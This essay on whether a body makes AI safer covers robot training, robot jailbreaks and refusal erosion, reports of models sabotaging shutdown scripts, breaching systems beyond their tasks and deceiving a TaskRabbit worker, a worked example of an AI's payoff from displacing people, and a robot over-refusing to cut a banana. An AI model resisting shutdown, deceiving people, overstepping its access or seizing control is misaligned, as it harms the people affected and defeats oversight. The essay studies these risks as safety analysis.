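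If they are right, the harm comes from experience and human writing together. The model learned to cheat from rewards, and it had already learned from text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways. An agent that had never read anything might learn to cheat on tests without turning to blackmail. But it would also lack the examples of decent behaviour that language models learn from. Byrnes regards a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, because it gets its habits from people, and most people aren't secretly callous. He doesn't think kindness would be good evidence of this in an agent that had learned mainly from rewards.

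An agent that starts with human writing and then learns for years could end up somewhere in between. Minai warns in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that lifelong learning could erase an agent's "factory settings" for good behaviour. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that this needn't take long, since each run consisted of only 24 rounds of training.

### What robot recordings leave out

Suppose two people each steer a robot arm to put a knife in a drawer, one to tidy up and the other because they have seen a toddler coming. A novel would probably mention the toddler, but the two recordings could contain only the same joint angles and the same instruction, "put the knife away". A robot trained on those recordings would learn the movement, but not that putting a knife away is more urgent when a child is nearby.

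Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that such training, together with human corrections, more than doubled the rate at which its robot completed some of its hardest tasks. But a reward for folding a box depends only on whether the box gets folded. Unless someone also measures whether the robot got in a worker's way, training gives it no incentive to avoid doing so.

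First-person video contains far more social life. The Ego4D dataset, released in 2021, has 3,670 hours of video from cameras worn by 931 people in nine countries. It shows people cooking together, playing games and shopping, but they don't explain why they wait their turn.

In an example from Byrnes, if you see Ahmed queue for ice cream, you learn that he wants ice cream and that queueing gets it. This gives you a reason to queue only if you also want ice cream, or care about doing what other people do. Most people do care about that, so we can easily assume that people learn good manners just by watching others.

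Language models are unusual in that learning to predict a behavior also makes them more likely to produce it. A model that learns to predict polite text becomes more likely to write it, because its predictions and its actions are both words. Learning to predict video of people queueing doesn't make a model more likely to queue, because the video contains no motor commands. Robots that learn by copying recorded robot movements are more like language models in this respect, but only for the movements in the recordings.

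*EgoNormia* (2025), by MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues, tested whether models could tell from first-person video what someone ought to do next, in matters such as safety, privacy and how close to stand. In the first version of the paper, the best model got 45% of the questions right, compared with 92% for people. These models had read a great deal about manners, so knowing a rule in words was evidently not enough for them to recognise when it applied. Newer models may do better, but even a robot with written rules needs this skill.

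### Could robot training weaken refusals?

Chatbots learn in post-training to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this even when the new examples are harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chatbot on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers. The chatbot's rate of clearly harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from under 1% to about 16%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from about 5% to about 32%.

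Training a chatbot to control a robot could have a similar or stronger effect. In robot recordings, almost every instruction leads to a movement, so the model sees no examples of a robot declining to act. The output format may also matter. RT-2 controls a robot by outputting numbers, and although one of them can stop the robot, none expresses a refusal.

Eliot Jones and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could make common robot models produce almost any movement they chose by adding text to an instruction. The added text did not have to mention anything harmful. Moving a hand 20 centimetres to the left is dangerous only if something like a pan of hot oil is there, so a safeguard that looks for dangerous words would miss it.

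Neither study measured how much less often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests after learning to control a robot. Researchers would have to give one model the same dangerous requests before and after robot training, and count how often it refused in words and how often it refused to move. They would also have to check that it still understood the requests, because a model whose language skills had declined as much as the smallest PaLM-E's might obey only because it no longer understood what it was asked to do. Mixing examples of refusals into the robot training data might prevent some of the loss, as mixing in ordinary text can help a model keep other knowledge.

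### What children have besides bodies

A two-year-old bites another child, who screams. Her father comforts the other child, then tells her that biting hurts and asks her to say sorry. She learns from this experience, but more from how the other child and her father react than from the physical act of biting. A robot in the same room could record the scream, the father's words and his expression and still have no reason to behave differently next time.

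The girl does have a reason, because she wants her father's approval and probably dislikes the screaming. Byrnes thinks that evolution gave most people such social drives, and that the brain rewards us for fitting in and helping people we care about. Engineers cannot copy this, because nobody knows how the brain does it. Giving a robot its own needs, such as avoiding damage, would not be enough. Its designers would also have to make people's needs matter to it.

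Children start to help early. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 24 toddlers aged 18 months watched an adult struggle with simple tasks, such as reaching for a dropped clothes peg. All but two helped at least once, although the adult didn't reward them. But someone had already been feeding and comforting them for a year and a half, so the experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned.

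Explanations may help as well. In 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues found that toddlers were more likely to make amends for hurting someone if their mothers clearly explained how the other person felt. Part of the reason may be that kind mothers had naturally kinder children. But the finding fits the complaint in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post on Silver and Sutton's paper, that an account built mainly around rewards leaves out what people learn from one another through language.

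The strongest evidence that care matters comes from Bucharest, where researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. When Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) followed up the children at about age 12, boys from the foster care group were less callous than boys from the other group. Both groups had bodies that could be hurt, so bodily experience alone can't explain the difference. The families also gave the children more conversation and more to do, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of care. Good care also isn't always enough, as the two patients with early brain damage showed.

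Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of this experience. Thousands of years of breeding have also shaped dogs. In 2003, Ádám Miklósi and colleagues gave dogs and wolves an unsolvable problem. The dogs looked at a person's face sooner and for longer, even though the wolves had also grown up with people. What an animal learns from living with people depends partly on how inclined it is to pay attention to them.

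Even well-raised people and well-trained dogs sometimes behave badly, and Minai thinks we should expect no better from AGI. He would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. That standard is less reassuring for machines that companies can copy. A person who behaves unacceptably in one encounter in 10,000 is a good neighbour, but a million robots with that record, each dealing with 100 people a day, would do so 10,000 times a day.

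## Does a body make an AI easier or harder to keep safe?

A robot that misbehaves can only hurt people it can reach, while a chatbot can send messages to people anywhere, so some writers think a body makes an AI safer. But a body also lets an AI injure people physically, for example by dropping a kettle of boiling water on someone.

| | Embodied system | Disembodied system |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The body is in one place, but the model that controls it may be elsewhere | It may run at several sites, and can act on anything it can connect to |
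| Copying | Each new body takes materials and factory time, but the model copies like any file | Copies need only spare chips |
| Speed | Motors and momentum limit it | It can act in many places within a second |
| Undoing harm | People can replace a broken object, but an injury may be permanent | Backups can restore lost data, but nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Shutdown | A switch can cut power to the motors, though a walking robot may then fall on someone | A company can stop every copy it runs, but not copies on other people's computers |
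| Legal responsibility | The robot usually has a known maker and owner | Investigators may first have to find out who was running it |

### A body as a safeguard

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, suggests that a body may be a natural safeguard because it limits both experience and action. A person with one pair of eyes experiences events on a scale that other people can understand, whereas a mind spread across a network might experience them on a scale that nobody could follow. A body limits action because even moving a cup requires sending signals along nerves, tightening muscles and overcoming the cup's inertia. According to the essay, developers may be removing these limits by making models smaller, cheaper and easier to spread across networks. The essay raises the question of whether designers should use embodiment deliberately to keep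 an AI's reach manageable, though it does not propose confining every AGI to a humanoid robot.

The point about experience is speculative. A robot's controller can be a neural network as hard to interpret as a chatbot's, so having few senses does not make its aims any clearer. The point about action is much stronger. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 40 seconds to reach someone 60 metres away, which gives that person time to shut a door. By contrast, a message can cross the Atlantic in less than a tenth of a second, and a program can send the same harmful command to a thousand computers at once.

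But these limits apply to the robot's body, not to the model that controls it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, and that different robots can work as a team. *open questions in physical ai safety* describes other models that control several kinds of body with one set of weights. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the next version of DeepMind's system runs on cloud servers. Destroying one of its robots would not damage the model, and a dangerous flaw in the model could affect every robot it controlled.

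A security breach can also spread from one robot to another. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. The flaw could have let one compromised robot take over others nearby.

Designers could strengthen the safeguard by tying the model to its body. Hinton's mortal computation would do this, but few companies are likely to want it because they couldn't back up a robot's skills or pool what many robots had learned. A simpler option is to run the model on the robot and keep the robot offline. Google DeepMind already has a model that works without a connection. An offline robot can't attack distant computers, but its maker also can't correct a fault or stop it remotely.

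Both robots and software agents can be hard to shut down safely. A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. A software agent may be able to change the program that shuts it down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Robots and data centres can both have a switch that no software controls, but somebody has to notice the problem in time to use it.

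### Reaching the world without a body

A software agent can go wherever its connections allow, including into systems it has no permission to use. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful program from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

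The UK's AI Security Institute has studied this behaviour in simulation, using an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

Many of these agents were taking security tests in which their developers had told them to break into something, so the cases are only weak evidence that ordinary assistants will look for systems to attack. They are still strong evidence that an agent can escape the environment its developers meant to confine it to without having a body. A working barrier between the tests and the internet would have confined the agents much better than bodies would have.

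Attacks on computers can also injure people. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which processed blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. People carried out that attack, but a software agent could do similar harm without controlling a robot.

### Who would keep the machines running?

A model in a data centre still needs people to run power stations, replace faulty chips and make new ones. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled nearly all of the interruptions, but software can only work around a dead chip, and people still have to replace it.

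Meta traced 220 of the interruptions to faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody made repairs, about 39% of the chips would still work after ten years. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because power stations need fuel and operators.

This dependence could give an AI a reason not to get rid of people, whatever its goals are. Suppose an AI plans 50 years ahead and wants only computing power. The made-up figures below show how much it would get, in units of one year's use of every chip.

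| What happens | Share of chips the AI uses | For how long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI works for people, who give it some chips | 10% | 50 years | 5 |
| It displaces people, and the power soon fails | 100% | 1 month | 0.08 |
| It displaces people, and the power stays on, but 9% of chips fail each year | 100% at first | 50 years | About 11 |
| It displaces people, and robots do all the maintenance | 100% | 50 years | 50 |
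| It takes control, and people keep working | 100% | 50 years | 50 |

The figures don't include the risk that the attempt fails. Even so, they show that an AI's dependence on people protects them well only if something essential to the AI would soon break down without them. Slowly failing chips would not be enough to deter this AI.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that, by default, people and a misaligned AI would each do best by disabling the other, even though fighting would harm both. If the law let AIs own property and make contracts, both sides could gain from years of trade, and they would lose those gains if they fought. People would have more to offer in such trade as long as machines could not do physical work for themselves.

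An AI's dependence on people does much less to stop it from taking control and keeping them at work. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment. In a small example from 2023, testers had GPT-4 ask a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

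A researcher was helping GPT-4 in that test, and solving one puzzle is much easier than running an electricity grid. A grid needs thousands of workers, and some of them would ask questions or refuse. But many people already take instructions from managers they have never met, so they might not notice if the instructions started coming from an AI.

Capable robots would weaken the protection that comes from AI's dependence on people. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that physical AI could remove the limits that the cost and supply of human labour place on what humanity can build. The same robots could let an AI manage without people. Few such robots exist so far. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that companies will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. That is one new humanoid for every 44,000 of the world's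 roughly 3.6 billion workers. About five million industrial robots are in use, but most of them repeat a single task.

The number of robots matters less than what they can do without help. A million laundry-folding robots would still need people to repair them. Machines would stop depending on people only when they could run the power supply, make chips and build more robots. Making chips may be the hardest of these, since one machine for printing the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts.

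### Written rules for robots

Robots in homes and hospitals could hurt people long before robots could run a power station. One way to prevent this is a "robot constitution", a list of rules that developers include in a model's instructions. OODA Loop's *Google wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’* (2024) describes an early version for a fleet of 53 office robots. Under it, the model had to avoid tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints got too high, and each had a physical off switch. A robot that followed such cautious rules couldn't cook dinner or help someone out of bed.

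Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write more detailed rules in five steps:

1. A model looks at a picture from the camera of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks. It suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The model writes good and bad instructions that a robot might receive in the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones.
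4. The model goes through the rules and adds each one to the constitution, unless it repeats or conflicts with a rule already there.
5. The model imagines a case in which a rule would go wrong, and amends the rule. For example, a ban on injuring people could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended rule tells the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable, and compared the model's answers with people's. Some of the questions came from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The rules came from the altered pictures or, in some constitutions, from science fiction. In an "adversary" version of the test, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

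| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended up to ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The researchers' best result, 84.3%, is the average of the two versions. In the normal version, the 128 rules scored only about four points higher than no rules, and slightly lower than two lines about being a good person. Rules helped far more in the adversary version. A specific rule, such as "do not leave the fenced area", works even if the model's sense of good and bad is corrupted. But the comparison is a little unfair to the model without rules, because the researchers asked it a vaguer question.

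The 128 rules also totaled about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which would slow down a robot that had to process them before acting. A 32-rule set, less than a twentieth as long, averaged 82.3%.

Even with the 128 rules, the model got about one in eight judgements wrong in the normal version. Models can also be too cautious, as in a live demonstration where one objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can cover every case, and that a model also needs common sense to interpret its rules.

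Another experiment tested whether a second model could catch dangerous commands from one that attackers had already fooled. With a suitable constitution (a set of written rules), the second model caught the commands in all seven driving situations, but with some other constitutions it missed two. This is a promising use for written rules, but seven situations are too few to show that it would work reliably.

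### Recognising danger and refusing

A rule doesn't help if the robot can't recognise when it applies. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models from September 2025 on a new version of ASIMOV. Given written descriptions of risky situations, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When recognising risks in videos, GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate and Claude was 27 points less accurate.

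The models also had trouble with the limits of a particular body. Jindal and colleagues told them a robot's limits, such as how much it could lift or what kind of gripper it had, then asked them to point to objects in a picture that it could safely handle. Depending on the model, the answers broke these limits 38.6% to 75% of the time. Smaller models generally did worse across the tests, which is a problem because robots often need small, fast models to react in time. Newer models may do better, and the pictures and videos were artificial, so results in real rooms could differ.

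A model may obey a dangerous instruction even when it recognises the danger. In RoboHarm, a 2026 test, three models controlled the same pair of real robot arms. Researchers gave each model five dangerous instructions, including one to stab a baby doll, 20 times each. The results below come from Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

| Model | Refused | Tried and failed | Completed |
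|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 46 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 38 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 94 | 6 |

Claude refused all 20 times it was told to stab the doll, but refused none of the other 80 instructions. MolmoAct2, from the research institute Ai2, has no way to refuse in words. It completed the fewest dangerous tasks, but only because it failed at nearly everything. Clumsiness prevented far more harm than refusals, so more skilful robots could be more dangerous unless their judgement improves too. The test used only one wording for each instruction, and other wordings might give different results.

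People may also disguise a dangerous request. Researchers warn in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that robots could inherit language models' weakness to such tricks, with physical consequences. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of how well models resist disguised requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises a robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both sets of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the ones it reports. The test has 1,500 requests, according to UA.News, so a model that resisted 99.5% of them would still obey seven or eight.

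### Safety that does not depend on the model

A robot should not rely on a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether it is safe to swing a metal arm near someone's face, according to Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*. The article recommends zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works even if the AI fails.

Industrial standards already take a similar approach. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial robots in ISO 10218, and gave early guidance on robots that work beside people in ISO/TS 15066 (2016). One method in that guidance is to limit how hard the robot can press on a person. For the face, the limit is 65 newtons, about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. Another is to make the robot stop before anyone reaches it, which requires a minimum distance:

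**distance = how far the person walks + how far the robot moves before it reacts + how far it moves while braking + a margin for error**

Suppose a woman walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake. In that time she walks 0.8 metres, and the arm moves 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. The minimum safe distance is therefore 1.1 metres, before adding any margin for error. If the robot first had to wait another second for a response from a distant model, the minimum would be 3.7 metres, which is more than many kitchens allow. This is a good reason to keep emergency stops on the robot itself.

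Limits on force and distance don't stop a robot from gently handing a child a cup of hot coffee. They also work best when engineers know in advance what a robot will do and where, but a general-purpose robot may get a new task every few minutes. Cutting the power to a legged robot can also make it fall. In 2025, ISO was working on a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

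Google DeepMind uses semantic, physical and operational layers of protection, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Semantic safety means understanding why an action, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, is dangerous. The company's robot models are designed to stop when people enter their working area, but it warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

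Passing a test of the model does not certify the whole robot. *ARC* (2026) makes this point about ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when unsure. A good score also doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Lindahl (2025) describes tests in which language models controlling robots received harmful instructions in everyday settings, such as helping an older person at home. Every model failed, and the researchers called for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine.

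Lawmakers also have to decide which machines such rules would cover. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, by Alden and Michael, gives the example of a law on humanoids that accidentally leaves out equally vulnerable robots because they have wheels.

Rachman and colleagues consider reliability a central need because people have to be able to predict what a robot will do. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Infobae reported that humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with 96% success at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. A misplaced bracket is usually cheap to fix, but a robot handing out medicine with that success rate would get 4 of every 100 doses wrong.

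Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoid robots in care homes by 2036, bringing residents water to take with their pills. They quote Jie Tan, a Google DeepMind robotics director, who expects robots to be part of daily life within 5 to 10 years. Brady is also credited on Gemini Robotics 2, so this is partly a developer's view. But the emphasis on reliability seems right even if robots take much longer to arrive.

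When a robot hurts someone, investigators have a machine to examine and usually an owner to question. But the fault might lie with the company that built the body, the company that trained the model, the care home that installed the robot or the resident who gave the instruction. Oxford Martin School notes that existing laws on product liability, warranties and consumer protection are untested in such cases. A revised European Union directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Someone injured by a faulty medical chatbot could therefore bring a claim against its maker, as they could with a faulty robot.
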